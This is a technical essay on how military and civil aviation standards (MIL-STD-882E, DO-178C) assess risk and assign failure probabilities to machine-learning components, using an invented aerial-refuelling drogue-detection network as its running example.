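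Like a flight clearance, a risk acceptance applies to a particular configuration and activity. The Department of Defense uses the term *event risk* for the risk in an activity such as a series of test flights or the first year of fleet use. One hazard may therefore need several acceptances as the programme moves from tests to service. In the Air Force, an acceptance also has a stated duration. If an official accepts a risk for the whole life of an aircraft type, the programme must set a date for repeating the assessment with the data it has gathered by then, and must have a way of telling that official's successors about the accepted risk.

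NAVAIR's 2016 manual described how it could issue a flight clearance when evidence was incomplete. If its specialists found that a system met the requirements for safety of flight but still had questions about the system's airworthiness, NAVAIR would issue the clearance once the programme had documented and mitigated the risks. Whether to fly then became an operational decision based on risk. NAVAIR expected to use such clearances mostly for test flying, its least demanding category of uncrewed aircraft, and some contracted aircraft.

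The main difference from civil practice is that a military official of the right rank can accept the risk when an aircraft misses a required limit, provided that the programme has documented the shortfall. A manufacturer whose airliner misses a limit normally has to change the design. It can ask the regulator for an exemption or offer another way of reaching equivalent safety, but no official can accept a one in a million chance per hour of a catastrophic failure on the grounds that the airline needs the aircraft.

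### The separate route for software

When engineers rate software risk, the Department of Defense has them consider severity and, in place of probability, how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. The Department calls the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and says engineers cannot base it on historical data. Most software is written for one application, so engineers have no long record from identical items, as they do for pumps or generators.

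There are five *software control categories*:

1. *Autonomous* software controls safety-significant hardware, and nothing can detect a mistake and safely intervene in time.
2. *Semi-autonomous* software also controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. The category also covers displays to which an operator must respond immediately.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant* software issues commands that something or someone else has to complete, or supplies safety-critical information. The system has redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition.
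4. *Influential* software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's response.
5. Software with *no safety impact* does none of these things.

The engineer combines the category with the severity of the possible mishap to find a *software criticality index*:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
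| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigour*, the minimum set of checks on the software. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no checks.

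If an aircraft steers by the drogue network's output and nothing else can intervene in time, the network is in category 1. Its index is also 1, because a collision would be catastrophic. Adding one independent sensor that can trigger a retreat might move the network to category 2, but its index would still be 1. To reach index 2, the designers would need redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. Similarly, when classifying software changes, NAVAIR's manual put software that supplied flight-critical data to a flight-critical system in the most critical group unless a backup was immediately available.

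The Department warns engineers not to read the index as a risk level. Index 1 means that the software needs the most thorough checking, not that the design is unacceptable. But if the programme omits or does not finish the required checks, the index determines the risk level, which is high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper authority can accept the risk.

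A learned component could therefore be flown without anyone estimating how often it is wrong. If nobody can analyse the network's code in the required way, the programme records a high risk and asks the service's top acquisition official to accept it. That rating reflects only the missing analysis, so a network that is wrong on one approach in a hundred would receive the same rating as one that is wrong on one in a million if the programme had left out the same checks on both.

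If the completed checks have found a defect, the standard gives example criteria for rating its risk, again without a probability. The engineer counts the independent safeguards that could still prevent the defect from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if there are none, serious if there is one, medium if there are two and low if there are three. If testers found that low sun made the drogue network report a wrong position, and only a separate range sensor could then prevent a collision, the risk would be serious. A second camera facing the same sun should not count as another independent safeguard.

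### Airworthiness criteria and the Air Force advisory

MIL-STD-882E covers every kind of equipment. For aircraft, the services also use MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 handbook of airworthiness criteria. Each criterion comes with a standard and a method of compliance, and every programme adapts the list to its own aircraft. The adapted list is the aircraft's certification basis, the agreed set of criteria it has to meet.

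The handbook's criteria for flight control concern whether the aircraft stays controllable, including after failures, and whether its redundant channels can find and isolate a fault. Section 15 covers computers and software. Broadly, it asks engineers to identify every safety-critical function and trace it through the processors, programs and data links that carry it out. They must also show that the design tolerates faults and test the integrated system. If a drogue network supplied positions to the flight-guidance computer, engineers would have to account for it too.

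The U.S. Air Force advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), warns aircraft programmes that learned components typically do not meet all of the expectations in Section 15. The Air Force cautions that the usual tests and analyses may not be enough to verify such components to the level a safety-critical function needs.

The Air Force does not forbid machine-learning functions. Its two-page advisory tells programmes that they may need a special system architecture and their own adapted standards and methods of compliance, and asks them to consult Air Force specialists early in development. The advisory does not describe a suitable architecture or suggest a failure rate. In practice, a programme will have to negotiate its own certification basis.

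### The Navy's work on hazard analysis

The Navy's weapon-safety organisation, the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, paid for a more detailed study of the same problem. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), by Nagy and Sivapragasam with Loren Edwards, examines how MIL-STD-882E works when software contains learned components. Nagy and Edwards worked for NAVAIR's weapons division, and Sivapragasam for a warfare centre of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA).

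The team invented a system to work through the analysis in detail. Two robots each carry a hazardous package to the same person, and an image-recognition network guides them over the last stretch. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. Other learned components plan the mission and control how the robots walk. The team based the design on real naval research projects but had not finished building the system when they published, so their findings come from analyzing a design and not from a record of failures.

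In the early steps of the standard's process, engineers could identify the dangerous functions and assign the severity, control category and criticality index exactly as they would for ordinary software. But index 1 also requires code-level analysis, including testing that shows whether each condition in a program's decisions independently affects the outcome. The team concluded that full checks at this level would probably be impossible for a learned component.

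Their main advice was to give the component less control. Where a mishap could be catastrophic and the software controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information, the best category the software can reach is 3, which gives index 2 and removes the need to analyse the code. Designers could reach category 3 by adding a person or conventional equipment to check the output. For the drogue network, this is a reason to add independent sensors and monitors rather than keep testing the network alone.

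Moving to index 2 solves only part of the problem, because index 2 still requires analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code when even the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works.

The paper makes six recommendations for the analysis. Engineers should first decide whether a function needs special treatment, by asking whether its developers built it from approximate data, such as simulated images, or from a sample of the cases it will meet. A drogue network trained on a mixture of real and simulated images would meet both criteria. The programme should then justify using a learned component instead of ordinary code, and justify any autonomy the component has. The other three recommendations concern how to organise the later, more detailed analysis, what happens if the component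 receives corrupted data, and how well the training data represent real use. By answering these questions, engineers could discover a missing low-sun image before flight, but the paper sets no threshold for how many gaps are too many.

The team's slides for the same symposium, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (2021), compare a trained machine with a trained person. The team argues that in both cases people should define how likely the trainee is to succeed at a critical task. That goes further than MIL-STD-882E, which sets checks for software because its failure probability is so hard to determine.

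More recent official statements are mostly about work still to come. The Department of Defense's engineering office calls it "imperative" to develop system safety further for autonomy and artificial intelligence, and the working group on MIL-STD-882E draws on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. In 2026 a draft from a House of Representatives subcommittee proposed a system for reporting AI incidents in the Department. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, reports would cover unintended harm, operation outside approved limits and serious loss of performance, including events in which harm was only foreseeable. If the Department collected these reports along with the hours or approaches flown, engineers would have some of the service history they now lack. The draft does not cover what evidence an airworthiness specialist should accept.

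### Should an authority be able to accept a shortfall?

Military flying has purposes that a civil limit does not reflect. Grounding a surveillance aircraft may lead to deaths among troops who depend on it, and a commander can weigh that loss against the chance of a crash. The Department of Defense says it adapts its airworthiness assessments to the needs of its missions. When there is no time for an assessment, its 2024 policy requires the services to let commanders carry out missions with practical measures to reduce the risk.

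Risk acceptance also allows a programme to gather evidence. A team that had to prove a very low failure rate before the first flight could never collect the flight data that might support the claim. A hazard that would be intolerable in a large fleet may have only a small chance of causing a loss in a 100-hour test, and the team can reduce the risk further by flying over water or keeping other aircraft away. The process also records who accepted each risk and for how long.

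These arguments work best when the authority knows roughly how large the risk is. If a generator's measured failure rate is ten times the target, the official who accepts it can work out the likely losses. That isn't possible for a drogue network accepted because nobody could finish the required analysis, since there is no measured failure rate and the projected losses could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

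The boundaries in the matrix also matter more when the estimate is uncertain. Under the Air Force's figures, a catastrophic hazard with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is a serious risk, while one at 9 × 10⁻⁷ is a medium risk. Under the 2015 rules, the programme manager, who was also responsible for cost and schedule, could accept a medium risk without a more senior official's approval. For a learned component, a single assumption about how often the aircraft meets low sun could change the estimate by that much. Nagy and Sivapragasam list the programme manager among the people with a stake in AI safety, and describe that person as under pressure to meet a military requirement. They also list the service member who uses the system, who assumes that it is safe.

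As with the civil limits, small risks can add up. Suppose an aircraft has 20 separate hazards, each with a 5 × 10⁻⁶ chance per hour of destroying it. An official might reasonably accept each one as a serious risk, but together they would destroy one aircraft every 10,000 hours, a loss rate ten times NAVAIR's target for the least restricted uncrewed aircraft. Officials could detect this problem by applying a limit on total losses, but not by using the matrix alone.

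The people at risk may also have no part in the decision. The Air Force requires a programme to count the losses it imposes on others and to summarise the views of organisations whose people or aircraft are at risk, which should include the tanker's unit. Civilians under the flight path have no comparable representative. Some of the protection after a risk is accepted also depends on an operator. According to NAVAIR, its clearances pass on the remaining risk through warnings, cautions and notes, so that the operator can choose what to do. If an aircraft refuels with no human in or on the loop, no operator can act on a caution about low sun.

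## Why software is given an assurance level and not a failure rate

The level of rigour in MIL-STD-882E has a civil counterpart in the software levels of DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, and its European partner EUROCAE published DO-178C in 2011 to replace DO-178B, from 1992. DASA's *Aviation Software*, a chapter in the Australian military airworthiness authority's design manual, describes military programmes that apply MIL-STD-882E to the system and DO-178C to its software.

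Engineers choose the level from the worst failure condition the software could cause. Each level has a list of objectives, which are things the developer has to show about the software and how the team built it. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D*, which covers airborne software, a manufacturer that follows DO-178C has to satisfy all the objectives for its level. The levels also differ in how much of the code the tests must exercise, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) sets out:

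| Level | Worst failure condition | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | No safety effect | No coverage requirement |

Rapita's table has a "failure rate" column, with 10⁻⁹ next to level A. That figure is the limit for the failure condition, but readers can easily mistake it for a property of the software. DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". It also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, such as how quickly a team finds defects, because the models available in 2011 "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

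As a result, safety assessments treat software purely qualitatively, according to AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study of machine learning by aerospace companies, the FAA and NASA. The implicit assumption is that the work done for the assigned level is enough to stop a design error from contributing to a hazard. In a fault tree, this amounts to giving such an error a probability of zero.

### Random failures and systematic faults

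A random failure occurs when a part, such as a generator, wears out or breaks, and manufacturers can measure how often this happens. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, so every copy has it from the first day, and it shows whenever the triggering input occurs.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that failure rates don't suit software, which does not corrode or suffer fatigue. Many statistical models also assume that a program is equally likely to succeed every time it runs, which Daniels and Tudor think is usually wrong. They give the example of a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then produces a wrong output because a counter wraps round to zero. A tester who stopped just before the failure would have great confidence in the program.

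DASA similarly holds that engineers cannot describe software's risk in terms of likelihood, because software fails consistently when given the same inputs or conditions.

### The case for a failure probability

People who assign failure probabilities to software accept that its faults are systematic, but they argue that nobody knows when a triggering input will arrive. Suppose a program always fails when the sun is directly behind the hose, which happens on one approach in 5,000. The chance of failure on the next approach is then 1 in 5,000, even though the program fails every time that situation occurs.

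Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, defend this view in a reply to Daniels and Tudor. The simplest model treats each use of the software as a demand on which it fails independently with a fixed probability, like tosses of a biased coin. They find this model reasonable for the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, since a year might pass between demands. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software-based primary protection system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met this requirement.

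Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that runs perfectly for four years and then fails on 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a sampling mistake, because the tester should have included all the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly replies that the counterexamples violate the model's conditions, so they do not discredit it where those conditions hold.

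Both sides agree that testing cannot establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands. Daniels and Tudor rely instead on the service record. They write that in nearly 30 years no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive but point out that citing it is an incomplete statistical argument. Daniels and Tudor would still have to show that following the standard produced the record and establish how likely the next aircraft type is to match it. The objection is stronger for a drogue network, because the record comes from programs written by people.

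The drogue network is also a better candidate for the coin-toss model than most software. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple program that keeps no memory of earlier runs, and a frozen network that works from one image at a time has no such memory. But successive images from one approach look much alike, so an analyst would have to count each approach, rather than each image, as one toss.

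### What level A demands of ordinary code

Developers who follow DO-178C break the system's requirements down first into *high-level requirements*, which state what the software must do, and then into *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough to write code from directly. The developers record which code implements each requirement and which requirement justifies each piece of code. This two-way record is called *traceability*.

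Testers then write tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, notes that the person who coded a low-level requirement must not write its test cases. After running the tests, the team measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests exercised. An unexercised line can mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the line should not be there.

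For example, suppose a requirement states that the aircraft must retreat if the drogue is less than 5 metres away and the closing speed is above 1 metre per second. A programmer writes:

```
1  command = "continue"
2  if distance < 5 and speed > 1:
3      command = "retreat"
4  if tanker == 7:
5      command = "continue"
```

The first test uses a distance of 4, a speed of 2 and tanker number 1. The program correctly commands a retreat, but line 5 doesn't run. The requirement gives testers no reason to try tanker 7, so no test runs line 5, and someone has to explain it. Perhaps the programmer added lines 4 and 5 for a trial and forgot them. The team deletes them because in service they would cancel every retreat behind tanker 7.

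The first test now runs all three remaining lines, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the decision on line 2 is false, such as a distance of 10 and a speed of 2. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, which shows that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes a third test, with a distance of 4 and a speed of 0.5. If the programmer had typed 0.1 instead of 1 on line 2, only the third test would fail.

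Full coverage can still miss mistakes. If the programmer had typed 6 instead of 5, all three tests would pass, and catching the error would take another test, such as one at 5.5 metres. Coverage also cannot show that the requirement is right. If the aircraft needs 8 metres to stop, the program meets the requirement and is still dangerous. Daniels and Tudor find this pattern in real accidents. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one factor was a requirement, correctly implemented in the software, that delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight.

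### The same demands on a neural network

Engineers can trace the code that runs a network, because it only carries out simple arithmetic, but they cannot trace the weights. If a reviewer asks why one weight is 0.0312, the only answer is that training left it at that value. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) concludes that developers can no longer use traceability to show that they have implemented every requirement. Cofer (2023), in slides for the avionics company Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to such components, because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that trace to particular requirements.

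Structural coverage of a neural network is easy to achieve and means very little. A simple network performs the same steps on every image, and its only decision is whether a value is negative. One image produces thousands of negative and non-negative values, so a single photograph of empty sky could exercise every line of code and both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, that photograph would also satisfy the coverage rule for level A. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer confirm in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 percent coverage. In the five-line program, the rule about tanker 7 stood out because no test had run it. A similar quirk learned in training would be spread across weights that the network uses for every image, so the coverage report would not reveal it.

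Developers also cannot write a complete requirement. They can specify that the reported position must be within half a metre of the true one, but they cannot describe how a drogue looks in every light, at every angle and through a dirty lens in enough detail for a programmer to code from. Vidot and colleagues make the same point about runways, for which developers use large numbers of images to fill in what they cannot put into words. AVSI does not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because the set may be incomplete and nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the network will receive. Human review of the images is a weak safeguard, since changes too small for a person to see can make a network's output wrong.

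A reviewer also cannot find unintended behaviour by reading the code. According to Vidot and colleagues, training can introduce behaviour that the usual checks neither measure nor prevent, for example when some training images are mislabelled. DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing as an alternative method. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes it for networks whose inputs can take only a limited set of values, with every valid combination checked against a formal specification. That could show whether a network with a few coarse numerical inputs has unintended behaviour, but a drogue camera produces far too many possible images to test, and nobody has a formal specification of the right answer for each.

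The stricter levels of DO-178C require evidence beyond tests of behaviour, and a network cannot supply it. Some engineers think this difficulty is overstated. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace sees no need to reinvent assurance, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. His argument is persuasive where tests of behaviour are enough evidence by themselves.

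### The argument for low-criticality components

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) argue that a learned component can meet all the existing objectives at level D. They assume that their example, a deep neural network, does not learn in flight and that the conventional software around it follows DO-178C. They also assume that developers finish training the network before the software process begins, then give it to programmers as a design to implement.

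The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. In DO-178C's terms, the trained network becomes the low-level requirements, while ordinary written high-level requirements cover its function, performance and operating conditions. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements and requires no structural coverage, so developers don't have to trace or review the weights. They still have to test the finished code against the high-level requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a data file, like a configuration table, but ruled it out because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

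The argument that a network can comply is sound at level D, but it works because level D requires so little. Complying does not make the network's mistakes any easier to find. The argument fails at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply. A drogue network whose wrong output could cause a collision would be at level A.

The FAA has accepted a level D case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency and Collins Aerospace agreed on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the advice. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers should be able to compare their outputs. No such reference algorithm exists for finding a drogue in an image.

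*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to level C. The system reads airport signs through a camera, so that the aircraft can warn the crew or brake before it crosses a holding position without permission. Two networks of different designs, each developed to level D, run side by side. Different people built them, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks identify different signs, or if the boxes they draw around a sign overlap too little.

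The team analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model instead of the final code. For the other five, including traceability and test coverage, its only justification was the use of two networks and a monitor.

That justification depends on the networks making different mistakes, and the team does not report how often both are wrong together. It set the overlap threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, which does not limit the rate of undetected errors. Both sets of images also follow the same list of weather conditions, times of day and distances, so anything missing from the list could be missing from both. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Daniels and Tudor, gives some reason for concern, because separately written conventional programs failed on the same tests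 substantially more often than expected.

A version that would help steer an aircraft on the ground without a pilot would need level A or B, and the team left it for future work. A draft international standard for learned components also stops at level C, according to Jahn (2025), and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B.

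## What a failure probability can mean for a learned component

An engineer drawing a fault tree for "wrong drogue position, no warning" can look up failure rates for the camera and the processor. The tree also needs an entry for the network, or a reason to omit it. Engineers have proposed three approaches. They can treat the network as software and give it no failure probability. They can treat it as a sensor, with an error rate measured under realistic conditions. Or they can assign the probability to the aircraft function and work out from it how well the network has to perform.

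### Treating the network as software

Giving the network no failure probability keeps the existing rules intact, because DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software and a network runs as software. It also avoids precise-looking figures with little evidence behind them.

But leaving the entry out has the same effect as entering zero, which is defensible only if development has removed nearly all the dangerous mistakes. Programmers correct the dangerous mistakes they find in ordinary code before release, whereas a team that trains a network knows that mistakes remain because it has counted them on the test images. More training may reduce the count but rarely brings it to zero. An engineer can't reasonably enter zero for an event that the team observed on one test image in a thousand.

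Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, argue that engineers should not treat learned components as classical software. The group came mostly from French aerospace, car and rail organisations. They want the acceptable error rate of a learned model to be part of the system's specification, as it is for hardware, and they distinguish three cases:

- If the model's error rate is much higher than the risk the system can accept, stricter development won't help, and the designers need an independent safeguard.
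- If the two are of similar size, the model's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes both matter, and together they have to fit within the accepted risk.
- If the model's error rate is much lower, engineering mistakes dominate and the existing standards are enough.

An engineer needs at least a rough error rate to know which case applies, even if it turns out to be the last one.

Delseny and colleagues also call learned models "fundamentally stochastic", but this is a weaker argument for assigning a failure probability, because a frozen network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The better reason is that the developers know errors remain in the network.

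The software treatment still suits the code that surrounds and runs the network. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Pai (2025) uses both treatments in one fault tree for an alert that warns taxiing pilots about "No Entry" signs. Pai follows the usual practice of leaving out logic errors in the conventional software, but includes the network's insufficient performance, which Pai acknowledges departs from convention.

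### Treating the network as a sensor

A learned model "can be seen as a traditional sensor", according to the *VLS Project Report* by Daedalean and the FAA on a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway. As with any instrument, the output may be imprecise because the model is poor or because conditions make measurement difficult.

Pai gives this idea an exact definition. In symbols close to Pai's:

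P(failure) = the sum over all possible inputs *x* of *w*(*x*) × P(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is how often input *x* occurs in use, and *w*(*x*) is 1 if the network's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The only randomness is in P(*x*), which depends on the tankers, weather and light that the aircraft encounters. The failure probability therefore describes the network in a particular use. If a squadron starts flying at dusk, the failure probability of the same network can change.

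Engineers can't list every image a component might receive, so they describe the conditions it will work in. The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the component is allowed to work. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, gives one for a network that helps pilots line up with a runway. It covers heights from 50 to 3,000 feet, distances up to 10 kilometres and ground speeds of 120 to 160 knots, in daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. The *usage profile* adds how often each condition occurs, such as the share of approaches flown with the sun between 5 and 10 degrees above the horizon, and it can differ widely between two operators with the same domain.

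Durand and colleagues used this method to calculate their runway detector's failure probability, which was limited to 10⁻⁴ per approach. They trained the detector on about 28,000 real and synthetic images covering all 65 airports used by their company's cargo airline, so that runways seen in service should not be missing from the training data.

The calculation described the domain by two quantities, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. It assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees and that distances run from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances the most common. An algorithm chose combinations of angle and distance, checked whether the detector found the runway in each, and used the results to build a simple model of where the detector fails. Weighting those failures by how often each combination occurs gave a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the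 limit.

The team had stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds, to show what an applicant could do after missing a target. The applicant could improve the network, or switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which the team says would meet the limit. Narrowing the domain this way is legitimate, and flight clearances restrict aircraft in much the same way. But the aircraft then needs something else to guide it from farther out, and a reliable way to detect when it has crossed the boundary. Detecting the boundary is easy for distance and much harder for a condition such as "no glare on the hose".

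The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed distances. Under the team's assumption, only about 18 percent of positions are more than 2 nautical miles out, where most of the failures must occur if the restriction works. An aircraft that flies in from 4 miles at a steady speed spends half its time beyond 2 miles, so a profile based on time would have given the same detector a higher failure probability.

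The units don't match either. The calculation gives the share of positions at which the detector fails, while the limit is per approach. Each approach passes through a range of distances, so a detector that always failed between 3.9 and 4 miles would fail briefly on every approach that began at 4 miles. Yet it would add less than 0.2 percent to the calculated probability. Whether those brief failures matter depends on what the aircraft does with the detector's output.

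The comparison with a sensor also has limits. Engineers usually have some idea from an ordinary instrument's physics of how it will behave between tested conditions. They have no such guide for a network, whose errors can be completely different in kind from its normal imprecision. During one of the FAA's test flights, the Daedalean system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. A figure for its typical error in measuring runways would not have covered that mistake.

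### Why test accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers usually report the share of test images a network gets right, or its average error, but neither measures the rate of dangerous failures.

Errors differ in how much harm they do, and some do none. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car that detects pedestrians. Missing a pedestrian could be catastrophic, while seeing one who isn't there causes needless hard braking. The loss functions used in training usually don't distinguish between the two errors.

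For a network that outputs a position, the average error can hide dangerous cases. If 99 positions are off by 2 centimetres and one is off by 3 metres, the average error is about 5 centimetres. Dalla Corte instead proposes an *exceedance rate*, the share of test outputs whose error is above a safety threshold. The threshold should come from regulations if they set one, or otherwise from the tolerance of an equivalent conventional system. If neither exists, engineers have to agree on one with the authority. They can calculate it by dividing the largest deviation the whole system can tolerate by how much the system magnifies the network's error. If a refuelling probe can be 1 metre off and the guidance doubles any error in the drogue's position, the threshold is half a metre.

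The failure rate per hour also depends on how many obstacles the network encounters. Suppose it misses one obstacle in 1,000. Delseny and colleagues assume that a car in a city meets one obstacle a minute, which gives 0.06 failures per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same network fails 0.001 times per hour.

Harm may also require several errors close together, because the aircraft can smooth out or reject a single bad value. Dalla Corte gives formulas for converting a per-image error probability *p* into a probability per flight hour, where *N* is the number of images in an hour:

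| What causes the failure | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| A single wrong output | 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* |
| *k* wrong outputs in a row | (*N*/*k*) × *p*^*k* |
| At least *m* wrong outputs in a short window | About *N* × the probability of *m* or more in one window |

The choice between them greatly changes the failure probability. For example, a camera might supply 5 images a second, or 18,000 an hour, to a network that is wrong on 5 percent of them. If one wrong output counts as a failure, a failure within the hour is practically certain. If a failure requires seven wrong outputs in a row, the formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition.

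That result is too low even if its assumptions hold. The formula divides the hour into separate blocks of seven images, but a run of seven can start at any image. Counting every starting point gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. All three formulas also assume that each error is independent of the last, which is a much bigger problem. Dalla Corte calls this a strong assumption and leaves the conversion out of the main method, presenting it as a possible starting point for later work.

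An average over the test set can also be wrong for a particular operator. In an example in the thesis, the exceedance rate is 0.3 percent by day in good visibility and 4.8 percent at night in poor visibility. The overall rate is 0.8 percent because most of the test samples come from the easier conditions. A rescue helicopter that flies mainly at night in poor visibility would have an exceedance rate about six times the overall rate.

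The test images may not represent real use. EASA and the avionics company Daedalean note in a joint report that performance guarantees depend on identifying the operating space correctly and on both the test data and the images received in service being independent samples from it. They cite a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell the time of day. Such a network could score well on test photographs with the same link between tanks and time of day, but it would be useless in the field. Delseny and colleagues conclude that probabilities measured on a dataset can't serve as safety indicators as they stand.

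A network's own confidence score doesn't solve the problem. Many networks give each answer a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability of being right. Delseny and colleagues warn that it usually isn't one unless developers have calibrated the scores against separate data. Answers scored 0.99 may be right only 90 percent of the time, and a network can give a very high score to its answer about an image unlike any in its training data.

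### An illustrative case: ten wrong images in a row

In this invented example, an uncrewed aircraft makes one refuelling attempt per flight hour. The camera takes 600 images during the attempt, and the network gives a dangerously wrong drogue position on 1 image in 1,000. The guidance system can tolerate a few of these errors, but ten in a row cause harm.

If the errors are independent, the probability that ten particular images in a row are all wrong is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. A run of ten can start at any of 591 images, so the probability of harm is about 591 × 10⁻³⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ per attempt. With one attempt per flight hour, the probability per flight hour is the same, which is more than a billion billion times lower than the civil limit of 10⁻⁹.

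Now suppose that the errors last for a whole attempt. In 999 attempts out of 1,000 every position is good, and in the remaining attempt all 600 are wrong, perhaps because the tanker's drogue is an unfamiliar colour. The network is still wrong on 1 image in 1,000, but the probability of harm is now 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a million times higher than the civil limit.

The result can be even worse if the errors come in shorter bursts. An attempt has an average of 0.6 wrong images. If these always came in bursts of exactly ten, about 6 attempts in 100 would contain a burst, and each burst would do harm. This is the highest probability of harm possible at this error rate, because every harmful attempt contains at least ten wrong images. If no burst had more than nine images, there would be no harm.

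| Pattern of errors | Images wrong | Probability of harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never ten in a row | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Whole attempt wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bursts of exactly ten | 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 100 |

An accuracy of 99.9 percent is therefore almost no evidence of how safe this network is. The team has to find out how its errors are correlated, meaning how much more likely an error becomes once another has occurred. It can start by checking how often an error on one image is followed by an error on the next. If the errors are independent, this happens after 1 error in 1,000. If it happens after 9 in 10 and the errors otherwise follow no pattern, the probability of harm is about 2 in 100 per attempt.

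Strong correlation is the realistic assumption, because glare, a dirty lens or an unusual drogue affects many successive images in the same way. During one approach on a test flight, for example, the Daedalean system slightly underestimated its height and its distance from the runway because its database had the runway width slightly wrong. Averaging over more images would not have removed the error. On the final landing of that flight, in low light well outside its intended conditions, the system didn't find the runway.

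A test with 60,000 images from 100 attempts provides evidence about only 100 attempts, and perhaps about fewer independent situations if all the attempts took place on the same afternoon.

The probability of harm also depends on the usage profile. Suppose the errors last for whole attempts and occur only in low sun, which affects 1 attempt in 100. If the network is wrong on 1 attempt in 1,000 overall, it is wrong on 1 in 10 of the low-sun attempts. If the squadron then moves to dusk operations, with low sun on 1 attempt in 5, the probability of harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

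### Deriving a requirement from the aircraft function

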